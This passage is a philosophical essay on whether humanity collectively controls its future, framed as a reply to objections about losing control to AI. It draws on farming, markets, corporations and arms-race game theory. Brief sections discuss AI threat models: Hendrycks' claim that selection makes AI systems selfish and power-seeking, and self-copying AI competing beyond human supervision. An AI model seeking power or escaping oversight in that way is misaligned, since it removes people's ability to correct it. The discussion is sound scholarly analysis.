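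This is difficult to extend to humanity. Another philosopher, Stanley Bates, pointed out that the groups in Held's cases all had at least an informal way of deciding, since their members could talk to one another. Petersson discusses a country whose people could have overthrown a dictator if most of them had acted together. If the regime kept them from communicating well enough for anyone to start a joint revolt, he wouldn't hold them responsible for not starting one. He thinks whole populations will rarely if ever meet his conditions for collective blame. Schmid puts less weight on organisation and argues that what matters most is whether the strangers have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. A few people around a girder could have that knowledge, but it is much harder to see how eight billion people could.

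Collins separates what a group can do from what it ought to do. On her account, an unorganised group can produce an outcome if each member can play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it. The members don't need to know that they are contributing. By this standard, buyers and sellers can standardise the price of milk, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. Humanity can even have everyone who is able to touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Collins says that if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless we did this, nobody would doubt that we could. She thinks this definition of ability stops people from saying "we can't" when they mean "we won't".

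Still, she denies that humanity has a duty to stop climate change, even though it probably could. Duties are supposed to guide decisions, and humanity can't make decisions. If a giant loudspeaker ordered everyone to "halt climate change", each listener would reasonably feel that this was more than he or she could do.

Albertzart thinks Collins is too generous even about ability, because an ability is something an agent can choose to use. People who cross a lawn one by one will eventually wear a path in it, but she would not call that exercising a joint ability. She also imagines a large crowd of poor darts players, each with a one in 200 chance of hitting the bull's-eye. If a thousand of them throw, the chance of at least one hit is over 99%. Collins's definition would count this as an ability, but Albertzart argues that it is only a high probability. Holly Lawford-Smith, whom Albertzart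 quotes, goes further and says that there is nothing unorganised groups ought to do, because there is nothing they could do.

The aliens' message gives people a reason to touch their noses, but it also specifies what everyone should do and when, which an unorganised humanity would have struggled to decide for itself. So the example shows that people could carry out a plan they were given, but not that they could come up with one.

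The dispute over the word "ability" matters less for the question of control, because being in control means setting a goal as well as reliably achieving it, and Collins's account covers only the achieving. Sixty musicians who have never met may be able to play a symphony, in her sense, if each of them can play her part. But they can't choose between Brahms and Mahler until they have a way to decide as a group. Collins and Albertzart agree that humanity as a whole can't make such choices at present. If they are right, humanity does not control how much the planet warms, even if it has the ability to stop the warming.

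The musicians could meet and take a vote. Wringe (2025) argues in *What Can We Do?* that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no existing person or group could have prevented, as long as they could have formed a group that was able to prevent it. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi 2009) considers whether humanity could form such a group by organising itself democratically into something that acts like a state. Even if humanity could do this, it would not follow that it is in control now.

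### What the objection denies and what people fear

If "control" means civilizational control throughout, the conclusion of the no-control objection follows from its premises. This doesn't mean that humans have no control to lose to AI, though people often conclude that it does. Individuals can have control even if humanity as a whole doesn't. In the same way, a crowd in a railway station has never decided where to go, but each person in it can still choose a destination and fail to reach it.

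Garfinkel makes a similar point in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, using the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world without their knowledge. He suggests that these people may not have much less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but certainly have much less control over their own lives. Someone who finds the film frightening probably isn't worried about humanity losing a collective plan.

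Many fears about AI are about a particular person or institution losing control. A patient may fear that an automated system will refuse her treatment and leave her with nobody to appeal to. A government may fear that it will no longer be able to command its own army. Each has some control now and could lose it whether or not humanity has ever chosen its future.

People who warn about AI can make the opposite mistake and assume that humanity controls its future because individuals and governments control many things. Most adults in a free country decide where to live and whom to marry, and their governments can usually raise taxes and keep the electricity on. All of that could be true even if humanity as a whole weren't steering towards anything. Anyone who claims that AI would end humanity's control over its future needs other evidence that humanity has that control now.

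## Competition and cultural change that nobody chose

The best evidence that humanity lacks civilizational control comes from cases where competition changed how nearly everyone lived, although nobody decided that it should. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and leaves it significantly and lastingly different from what the most powerful actors would have picked at the start if they could. An evolutionary future could still be a good one.

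Assadi excludes some disappointing results. If three empires settled on a plan that none of them liked best, he would call the outcome chosen, because each preferred it to no deal. He also excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as politicians' competition for votes, which voters and lawmakers want.

### How farming spread

In Assadi's main historical case, farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. As populations grew, societies fought over land, and the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, almost everyone farmed, even though early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than foragers. Assadi's sources on health date from 1995 and 2009. Newer research supports the outline of his account but complicates it.

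Farming produced more food per acre than foraging, but not necessarily more per hour of work. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal farmers got about three-fifths as many calories from an hour's labour as foragers did. Farming could therefore feed more people on the same land while families worked longer for the same amount of food.

A way of life can make people sicker and still increase their numbers. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) observed this among the Agta of the Philippines, foragers some of whom have begun to settle and farm. The settled women and their children had more infections, and more of the children died. But the settled women also gave birth more often and ended up with more surviving children than the women who kept moving.

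Geneticists have found that farming reached most of Europe with migrants whose ancestors had farmed in Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. In Britain, these newcomers replaced most of the earlier population. But in central Anatolia, the first farmers descended largely from local foragers, who must have taken up farming without any invasion. Ancient DNA can't show how often farmers won land by fighting and how often they had more children.

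Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) studied the health of early farmers by comparing the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. The first farmers were about four centimetres shorter than expected relative to earlier foragers, which suggests hunger or illness in childhood. The gap shrank when the researchers allowed for differences in ancestry. Skeletons can also be misleading, because a disease marks bones only if the person lives with it for a while. Damaged bones may therefore come from people who survived illnesses that killed others quickly.

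Some communities tried farming and gave it up. David Graeber and David Wengrow point out in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that the builders of Stonehenge had stopped growing cereals and gathered hazelnuts instead, although they kept their pigs and cattle. Cereal farming later returned to Britain. This history is good evidence that early communities had some choice about how to live, but much weaker evidence that anyone chose the result for the world as a whole.

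It is less clear that almost no one *would* have chosen farming, as Assadi's definition requires. He says only that most people probably wouldn't have. A forager who could foresee the next thousand years might well have refused farming, but might have accepted it if they could also foresee antibiotics and a world in which most parents never bury a child. So whether the rise of farming fits the definition depends on how far ahead we imagine people could see.

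### How a small advantage takes over

Competition can be slow and still be decisive. Suppose that 1% of societies have some practice, such as conscription, and that the number of societies with it grows 1% a year faster than the number without it. They might conquer their neighbours, split into new societies, or attract imitators. The ratio of societies with the practice to societies without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 1% each year. If p is the share that have the practice after t years, then:

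p / (1 − p) = (1/99) × 1.01^t

| Years | Share with the practice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 17% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 680 | 90% |

Hardly anyone would notice conscription spreading in the first century, but it reaches half of all societies in about 460 years and nine tenths in about 680. This happens without anyone deciding that the world should adopt it, because each king only needs to want an army as large as his neighbour's. People in most of these societies might even prefer a world where no one had conscription.

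In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that cultural evolution is literally natural selection, because selection requires only things that tend to cause similar things in the future, whether or not genes are involved. Customs do this when people copy them.

The time needed depends heavily on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the practice would take about 4,600 years to reach half of all societies. The calculation also holds only if the advantage lasts, and a practice that helps a society of horsemen may not help one with railways.

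### Fish farms and tireless workers

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known statement of the idea that competition can leave everyone worse off. Moloch was a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander borrows him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run.

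If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700. An owner who switches his off earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every owner has the same reason to switch off, and once they all do, they earn nothing. Alexander also lists agriculture as an example. He thinks that in all his examples, competitors who sacrifice something they value for an advantage do better than those who don't, until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead.

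In the lake example, the owners can see what is happening, and a rule that bound them all would solve their problem. But the first people to plant barley could not have known what they were starting. Foragers would have needed both foresight and an agreement to stop the spread of farming, and they had no way of getting either.

Alexander also thinks four things have kept competition from making life much worse: spare resources, the limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. An employer can't make people work without sleep, for example, even if it would help him beat his rivals. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these restraints, though it might improve coordination.

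Ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom had asked what competition might do once such limits disappeared. He imagined minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy is productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, the minds remain conscious but lose humour, love and play, because those who work all the time outcompete the rest. He suggested a single decision-making body for the whole world as a remedy.

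Such scenarios are speculative, as Assadi says of his own examples. In one, settlers in space gradually lose out to rivals that use every resource to copy themselves and claim more territory. He also argues, without relying on these details, that even if competition later stopped and people were free to choose, they would choose according to values they had already acquired through competition.

### Drift when competition eases

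Alexander and Bostrom worry that competition will be too strong, but Hanson has recently come to worry that competition between cultures is too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, published on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that humans owe their success to copying one another's behaviour, while war, famine and disease eliminated groups whose habits didn't work. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and when one went wrong its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, he thinks, these have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, while their circumstances and norms change faster than ever, which he compares to driving faster along a winding road while the steering gets worse.

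Hanson worries about norms that people find hard to change on their own, such as how many children a couple should have. He isn't worried about gadgets or business methods, since firms still try many of these and drop the failures. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said he uses "drift" for cultural change that is caused neither by selection, in which some cultures win out over others, nor by an inherited programme for responding to circumstances, like the ways animals change with the seasons. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) says that today's rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason".

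In the same interview, he made a smaller-scale comparison with companies. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and can make a fortune by improving a company's culture, but he thinks those cultures usually get worse. He said most innovation within an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones. The host, Jim Rutt, who had led two corporate turnarounds, guessed that about a third of turnarounds succeed. If managers struggle to improve a company's culture, the leaders of a country, who have weaker powers and less to gain, should struggle even more to improve a national one. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on rough impressions, and countries differ from companies in more than size.

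In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson tried to measure the direction of cultural change in the West. He asked three language models to list a hundred changes in each of four periods and classify each as a move towards the ways of foragers, who were more egalitarian, or those of farmers. Of the changes the models could classify, 37% went towards forager ways in 1400–1726, 59% in the next century, 65% in the one after that, and 89% in 1926–2026. Hanson concludes that as people became richer and safer, they returned to habits that come more naturally to them.

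This is weak evidence, because the same models picked the changes and scored them, and "forager style" is a loose category. But if the figures are right, most recent change has not been random, and people have been moving towards a way of life that suits their nature. Nobody chose this for humanity, but it is very different from the futures Bostrom describes.

Hanson continues to develop the idea in posts from September and October 2026, including "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". In another, he warns that civilizations may keep falling and rising unless people find a way to make cultures adapt without mass death or breaking the world into separate pieces. His example of what might replace the present civilization is groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every twenty years. At that rate, about 400,000 Amish today would become 13 billion after fifteen doublings in three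 centuries.

One reader of Overcoming Bias called this a naive extrapolation that would break down within decades. In reply to a similar complaint, Hanson said he had called it a "straightforward projection" because he knew it was naive, but he still thought it more likely than any other equally specific scenario. That is a weak claim, since every specific scenario for the next three centuries is very unlikely. Another reader pointed out that ideas spread much faster from mind to mind than through births. Slavery, for example, lost acceptance without the slave-owning peoples dying out. If that reader is right, cultures could correct their mistakes long before the Amish outnumbered everyone else.

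Hanson's kind of drift isn't enough to support the no-control objection, because his definition covers some changes that people made on purpose. He blames much of the drift on activists who push for large cultural changes. For example, campaigners in many countries spent decades demanding votes for women and achieved their goal. This may well count as drift on his definition, since no culture had to outcompete another for it to happen. Cultural drift in his sense therefore isn't always value drift, since people may have reasoned their way to the change.

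Hanson has a partial answer. He said in the interview that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be glad. We should distrust such stories, but the winners may still have had good reasons. A better argument for the objection is that, as with farming, nobody chose the combined result of these campaigns. A century of separate victories over work, marriage, religion and schooling could produce a society that none of the victors had in mind. Whether anyone ought to resist such change is a separate question.

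### Why so many costly practices survive

Assadi concedes that modern societies keep practices that make them less competitive, which is hard to explain if competition decides how people live. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks nuclear power is generally safer and that relaxing the rules would make those countries more competitive. Some political constitutions and many features of the world religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

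These cases show less than they seem to, because weak selection takes so long. If a practice slowed a society's growth by 0.1% a year, the ratio of societies with it to societies without it would take about 700 years to halve. The United States Constitution has been in force for less than 240 years. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years, and it is far too early to tell whether he was right. But 700 years is also many human lifetimes. A few dozen men in Philadelphia deliberately wrote rules that have governed some ten generations, which is real institutional control even if competition eventually undoes their work.

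Rapid technological change may also interrupt selection before an advantageous practice has spread widely. Assadi credits this idea to a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war. The saying is a criticism only because wars change. In the example above, if a new technology removed the advantage of conscription after a hundred years, fewer than 3% of societies would have adopted conscription by then. Assadi adds that if technology stopped changing, selection would have time to work again.

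This reply is convincing for slow selection, but competition can also work quickly. Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* also argues that military and economic rivalry can push societies towards particular technologies whether they like them or not. In 1853, American warships sailed into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within about twenty-five years, Japan had railways, modern factories and a conscript army. Foresight made competition work faster here. Japan's leaders could see what was likely to happen to a country that didn't change, so the country changed without a rival having to replace its people.

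In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Garfinkel suggests that the available technology affects which kinds of society appear and last. He gives technology much more weight than drift, but allows that drift could matter more if selection became much weaker. Morris makes a similar case about energy in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He argues that small foraging bands reward people who value equality, while large farming societies reward people who value hierarchy. If Morris is right, modern values might suit an economy that runs on coal and oil, and we would not need Hanson's explanation that selection has weakened.

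If Garfinkel and Morris are right, Hanson has probably exaggerated how much values drift on their own. But that wouldn't mean humanity controls how its values change. The people who first burned coal to pump water out of mines, for example, did not intend the changes in views about hierarchy that followed.

### Breeding and blind selection

Selection can be deliberate. A wolf survives if it can hunt, but a sheepdog has puppies only if a farmer wants more dogs like it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use this difference to answer the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will tend to make AI systems selfish and hungry for power. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit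 the differences.

Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions as well. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not breeding the ones that bite. So we can't predict from Lewontin's conditions alone which traits will spread, because that depends on who or what does the selecting. They call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and feral once people don't. Domesticated things can still be dangerous, since people have also bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

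Boudry and Friederich apply the same idea to culture. People once picked up most customs without much thought, but over the past few centuries they have increasingly written down their laws, standardised their languages and redesigned their institutions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "de-Darwinizing" of culture. Boudry and Friederich suggest that blind selection may be losing its place as the main creative force on Earth. If they are right, the history of farming is a poor guide to the future, because the first farmers understood much less about what they were doing than people do now.

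But breeders can have foresight and still get a result that none of them wants. Bulldogs often struggle to breathe because generations of breeders selected for flat faces. Each breeder knew which puppies would win prizes and sell well, and a breeder who selected for longer noses would have lost customers to the others. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can likewise produce outcomes that no company intended.

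Competition doesn't always lead to harmful results. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, regulators set standards that apply to every company, and a disaster can help to ruin an airline, as the 1988 Lockerbie bombing did with Pan Am. Bulldog buyers put much less pressure on breeders to produce healthier dogs, because they like the flat faces and don't suffer the breathing problems themselves.

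## Markets as order without a director

Competition between firms works largely through prices, which let millions of people coordinate without a common plan. No official decides how much bread London will need tomorrow, yet the shops will have roughly enough. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in the eighteenth century that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". According to Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson*, this remark led the economist Friedrich Hayek to develop the idea of spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from many people's actions without anyone designing it. Languages are another example, since nobody planned English grammar.

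### What a price can do

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists argued over whether a government could run an economy from the centre. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought that a planning board with enough information could do it well. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could have that information. He allowed that a panel of experts might collect the scientific part, but much of what people need to know is local and short-lived. A shipper knows that a steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. A central board would receive such facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even when a decision depends on those differences.

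Hayek uses tin to illustrate how a market can produce order without a director. Suppose a flood closes a large tin mine. Its buyers look elsewhere and bid up the price. A food company moves some of its soup from cans to cartons, a scrap dealer finds that old cans are worth collecting, and the owners of a mine that had been too expensive to run reopen it. The demand for cartons then raises the price of cardboard, so people who have never thought about tin start using less cardboard. Thousands of people economize on tin without anyone ordering them to, and most of them know nothing about the flood. They would do the same if a new use for tin had caused the shortage.

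Hayek argues that the price system draws on more knowledge than any planner could hold, and he regards the absence of a planner as an advantage. He doesn't claim that the system is perfect, and he says that people stumbled upon it and are still far from making the best use of it. Each user of tin controls her own factory, but nobody controls the overall pattern. A planning board that tried to control it would lack an adequate model of the economy, which is one of the basic requirements of control.

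AI could weaken this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a shop chain can now analyse data from every till, so head office may know more about a customer's taste in ice cream than the local shopkeeper does. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Whoever owns the cafés has more reason to put effort into them. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together, and let α be the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

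λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get half the value alone, running the cafés together would have to make their effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to meet this condition. Central ownership may still be better when the condition isn't met. The result assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If the managers can't pass that knowledge on, local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will shift the advantage towards central ownership by turning such knowledge into data that headquarters can copy.

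An economy is much harder to run than two cafés, but the argument seems broadly right. Acemoglu (2023) accepts in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* that AI could in theory make central planning work, though he warns of economic and political costs even if the planners mean well. Hayek's argument may therefore hold for past economies but not for future ones. But a planner who knew everything about tin would still have to decide whose wants should count most. In a market, that depends on how much each person can spend.

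### Who steers a market

Suppose one resident of a small town has 100 units of money to spend and the 99 others have 1 each. She could lose a vote by 99 to 1, but she has just over half of the town's spending money. If the builders work for whoever pays, they might spend half their time on her swimming pool and half on everyone else's roofs. If a lakeside field came up for sale, she could outbid the other 99 even if they pooled all their money.

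Demand in this town follows what humans want, weighted by wealth. A person with no money has no effect on it, however badly he needs a roof. Even the rich resident doesn't control the town's economy. Although she can reliably get the field, she can't decide what bread will cost or whether the baker will move away.

Shoppers mostly affect what firms make this year, while investors have more effect on what anyone will be able to buy in twenty years. Investors decide which factories and research to pay for. They have to guess what people will want and be able to afford, so buyers' expected wealth affects their decisions too. People not yet born have no money to spend, so their wants count only if someone alive today cares about them or expects to profit from serving them.

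People do give orders inside a firm. Shareholders elect directors, who can close a factory or drop a product without anyone else's agreement. A market economy therefore contains thousands of organisations that are each run by someone, but nobody directs how they interact.

Lawmakers decide what people may own and sell. Nearly every country bans the sale of kidneys, for example, although there would be plenty of buyers. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) write in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that institutions such as deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission tempered the effects of markets, and that creating them took long and concerted effort. Ferguson, by contrast, described nations as stumbling upon their institutions. Both accounts are accurate for different parts of a modern economy.

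### Results that nobody wanted

Hayek's tin users respond to a flood because it raises the price they pay, but they have no such reason to respond to a harm that falls on somebody else. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make and a customer would pay up to $13 for it, but the dye does $5 of damage to fisheries downstream. The factory and the customer gain $3 between them, so the sale goes ahead, although people as a whole end up $2 worse off. Economists call the damage an externality, an effect on people who are neither buying nor selling. A tax of $5 a shirt would raise the cost to $15 and stop the sale, unless the factory found a cleaner dye. Carbon emissions are a much larger externality. As Farrell and colleagues note, a carbon tax could include the harm in prices, but only a state can impose one.

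Firms can also harm themselves by racing one another. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cut a signal's round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, at a reported cost of $300 million. Trading firms paid heavily to use it, because any firm with a slower connection would lose trades to its rivals. Within a few years, microwave towers offered even faster connections, and firms that wanted to keep up had to pay again. The rest of the economy seems to have gained little from the three milliseconds saved.

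Households do something similar when they bid for homes near a good school. If every family borrows an extra $50,000, the same number of children get places, but the winning families have larger mortgages. Each family chose its bid freely, though most might have preferred a rule limiting everyone's bids. NAB Amplify reports that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang has described the economy as a treadmill of our own making, which people could get off only if they all agreed to.

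This doesn't mean that markets usually produce results people regret. A family that buys a loaf of bread gets what it paid for. But, as with the spread of farming, nobody chooses the combined result of all the separate decisions.

### Markets and corporations as artificial minds

*Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) comes close to saying that a market nobody directs is directing itself. It expands an essay Farrell wrote for *The Economist* with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, and it starts from an internet joke that depicts a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, hiding behind a human mask. Farrell answers that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too. People use them to condense more knowledge than anyone could hold into prices, official categories and opinion polls, and they can ruin a person's life without anyone intending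 it. He agrees with Shalizi that the "Singularity", the moment when inhuman intelligence is supposed to transform the world, began with the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi himself calls this "a long-held semi-crank notion" in *On Shoggothim* (2023).

Farrell says that none of these systems, markets and chatbots included, is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, though people often talk as if they did. They say the same of existing AI, which is harder to accept now that AI systems plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But they seem right about markets. The price of tin rises when tin is scarce, but the market has no further goal that the increase serves.

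A corporation is a better candidate for an artificial mind, because it can count as an agent in List and Pettit's sense. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that a company must bring in revenue, whatever it sells, or it will go bankrupt or fall to a bigger rival, and that its board can replace a chief executive who gets in the way. He also said that companies sometimes pursue revenue by changing the law instead of the product. Carmakers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars, while planners built suburbs that suited drivers better than buses or trams.

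*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) made a similar comparison that month, between corporations and an AI that Elon Musk had described. The AI is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that both such a machine and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is a good idea. He conceded that humans run corporations and presumably have insight, but argued that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

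That concession weakens the comparison considerably. As Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out, a company's staff would resist a plan that killed them, and fear of prison may keep an executive from committing a profitable crime. Companies also depend on human workers and customers, and they face rivals and governments whose staff think as fast as their own.

Corporations are much cleverer than individuals at some tasks but not at others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, because its staff can divide up the work. Strategy is harder to divide, and in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet. Robert Miles, in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, considers a group that uses the best idea any member suggests. If the quality of people's ideas averages 100 with a standard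 deviation of 20, the best of 100 ideas will average about 150, and the best of 1,000 only about 165. (Miles gives lower figures, but they level off in the same way.) These figures are optimistic, since they assume that people's ideas are independent and that managers can recognise the best one. Miles adds that companies are slow to react, which is part of why governments can sometimes keep up with them.

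Chiang used the comparison to suggest that fears of AI are really about capitalism. Scott Alexander objected in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance is no evidence that either thing is harmless or will never exist, just as the existence of stars is no evidence that fusion power is impossible. According to *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, Katja Grace draws a different conclusion from the comparison, treating the track record of corporations as a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. But that record comes from organisations whose members were all human, so it is weak evidence about organisations whose members are not.

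The comparison supports part of the no-control objection. An organisation can pursue an aim that few of its members would choose for the world, and it can outlast everyone who set it up. But this does not show that nobody can stop it. In 1911, the US Supreme Court upheld an order to split Standard Oil, then one of the most powerful companies in the world, into 34 firms.

### Setting a goal without giving the orders

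Hayek's argument is much stronger against planning the details of an economy than against setting limits on it. In 1990, the US Congress decided to cut power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions, which were causing acid rain, to about half their 1980 level. It capped total emissions and let companies trade permits. Congress didn't need to know which power stations could cut emissions most cheaply, because companies that could do so cheaply made larger cuts and sold their spare permits to the others. By 2007, emissions were below the law's 2010 limit. Some of the reduction would have happened anyway, because falling rail freight costs made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming affordable further east. Still, Congress had institutional control over one part of a market that no one directs, because it chose a goal, had a reliable way of reaching it and reached it.

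Such control has gaps, and some come from the simplification that makes it possible. Farrell and colleagues describe how central banks came to follow a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability behind the 2008 financial crisis was building. Companies can also lobby the lawmakers who are supposed to restrain them, as Stross's carmakers did. The sulphur cap worked because one government had authority over every power station it covered, but no legislature can cap the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which warm every country regardless of where they come from.

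## International anarchy and the missing world decision-maker

The US Congress could cap sulphur dioxide emissions because it could punish any power company that ignored the cap. No authority above states can make and enforce decisions for all of them, a condition political scientists call international anarchy. Anarchy in this sense can last through long periods of peace, so the term doesn't imply chaos.

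The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) around the idea that states have no government above them. A householder who hears a burglar can call the police, but a government that sees an army crossing its border can only ask other governments for help. Nobody can make them come, so each state must see to its own security. Waltz compared the international system to a market because both arise from participants looking after themselves, and none of them intends the result.

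### How one state's safety threatens another

Unlike a market, which can supply London with bread without a director, states with no director often get something none of them wants. One reason is the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) describes this as the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Someone who puts bars on her windows alarms only burglars, but any navy strong enough to keep open the shipping lanes Britain needed could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

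Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the British often overlooked how much harm their own fleet could do to Germany.

A contented state can also expand in search of safety. Arthur Balfour, a British prime minister, complained that every few years the generals found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept moving further from India.

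### Two ways to end up in a race

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build up their arms or show restraint. In this table, higher numbers are better and A's number comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both restrain. This game is called the Stag Hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them might run off after a rabbit. A state that expects its rival to race should race too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. So states that want the same thing can fail to get it just because they don't trust each other.

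We can work out how much trust they need. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will restrain, then A can expect 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is better if

4p > 2 + p

so p must be more than two-thirds. A government that is only 60% sure of its rival should race, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

Now suppose that a state racing alone gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it could seize its rival's oilfields.

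| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true for B. So both race, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4. More trust wouldn't help, because a state that was certain its rival would hold back would take advantage by racing.

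States in a Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain restraint if they expect to play again. Suppose each state shows restraint until the other races, and then races forever. If d is the chance of another round after each one, restraint is worth 4/(1 − d) in total, while racing from the start is worth 5 + 2d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is one-third or more. States usually expect to deal with each other again, but a state that could be conquered in the first round can't rely on being able to retaliate in the second.

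Governments can also change the payoffs. If a wide sea or well-protected missiles raised the 0 in the Stag Hunt to 1, a state would need to be only a little more than 50% sure that its rival would show restraint before doing the same. Jervis mentions American analysts around 1960 who thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same change wouldn't help in a single round, because each state would still be tempted to race alone.

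How much anarchy matters depends largely on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. In 1914, most European leaders thought that whichever army struck first would gain a decisive advantage, so the armies rushed at each other. Nobody thought this about navies, because mines, submarines and coastal forts protected the ports, so the fleets prepared to defend themselves. Trenches and machine guns then turned out to favour defence on land as well. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory. He thinks a strong enough defence would make anarchy relatively unimportant among states of similar size, although they would still face shared problems such as pollution.

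### Which game are states in?

Two states can end up in an arms race in either game, so we can't tell from the race alone which one they are playing. To find out, we would need to know whether a government would still race if it were sure its rival would not.

Even secret documents may not show whether a government preferred acting alone to mutual restraint. In 1903, a British army memorandum on a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. As Jervis points out, it didn't mention the possibility that neither would build.

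How states behave when they can check on each other is better evidence of which game they are in. In a Stag Hunt, reliable inspection should end the race, because a state that sees its rival holding back has no reason to continue. If a state believes its rival is holding back and secretly races anyway, it is probably in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme after a 1972 treaty banned such weapons, but this may not be an example, because some of the people who worked on the programme believed the Americans were cheating too.

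A state's refusal to allow inspection is weaker evidence of hostile intent. Assadi notes that if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, it might make them easier to destroy. The weapons a state buys can also be a poor guide to its intentions. Landing craft look more threatening than coastal guns, but even a state that only wants to keep what it has can have a reason to prepare a quick attack, as Germany did before 1914 with France on one side and Russia on the other.

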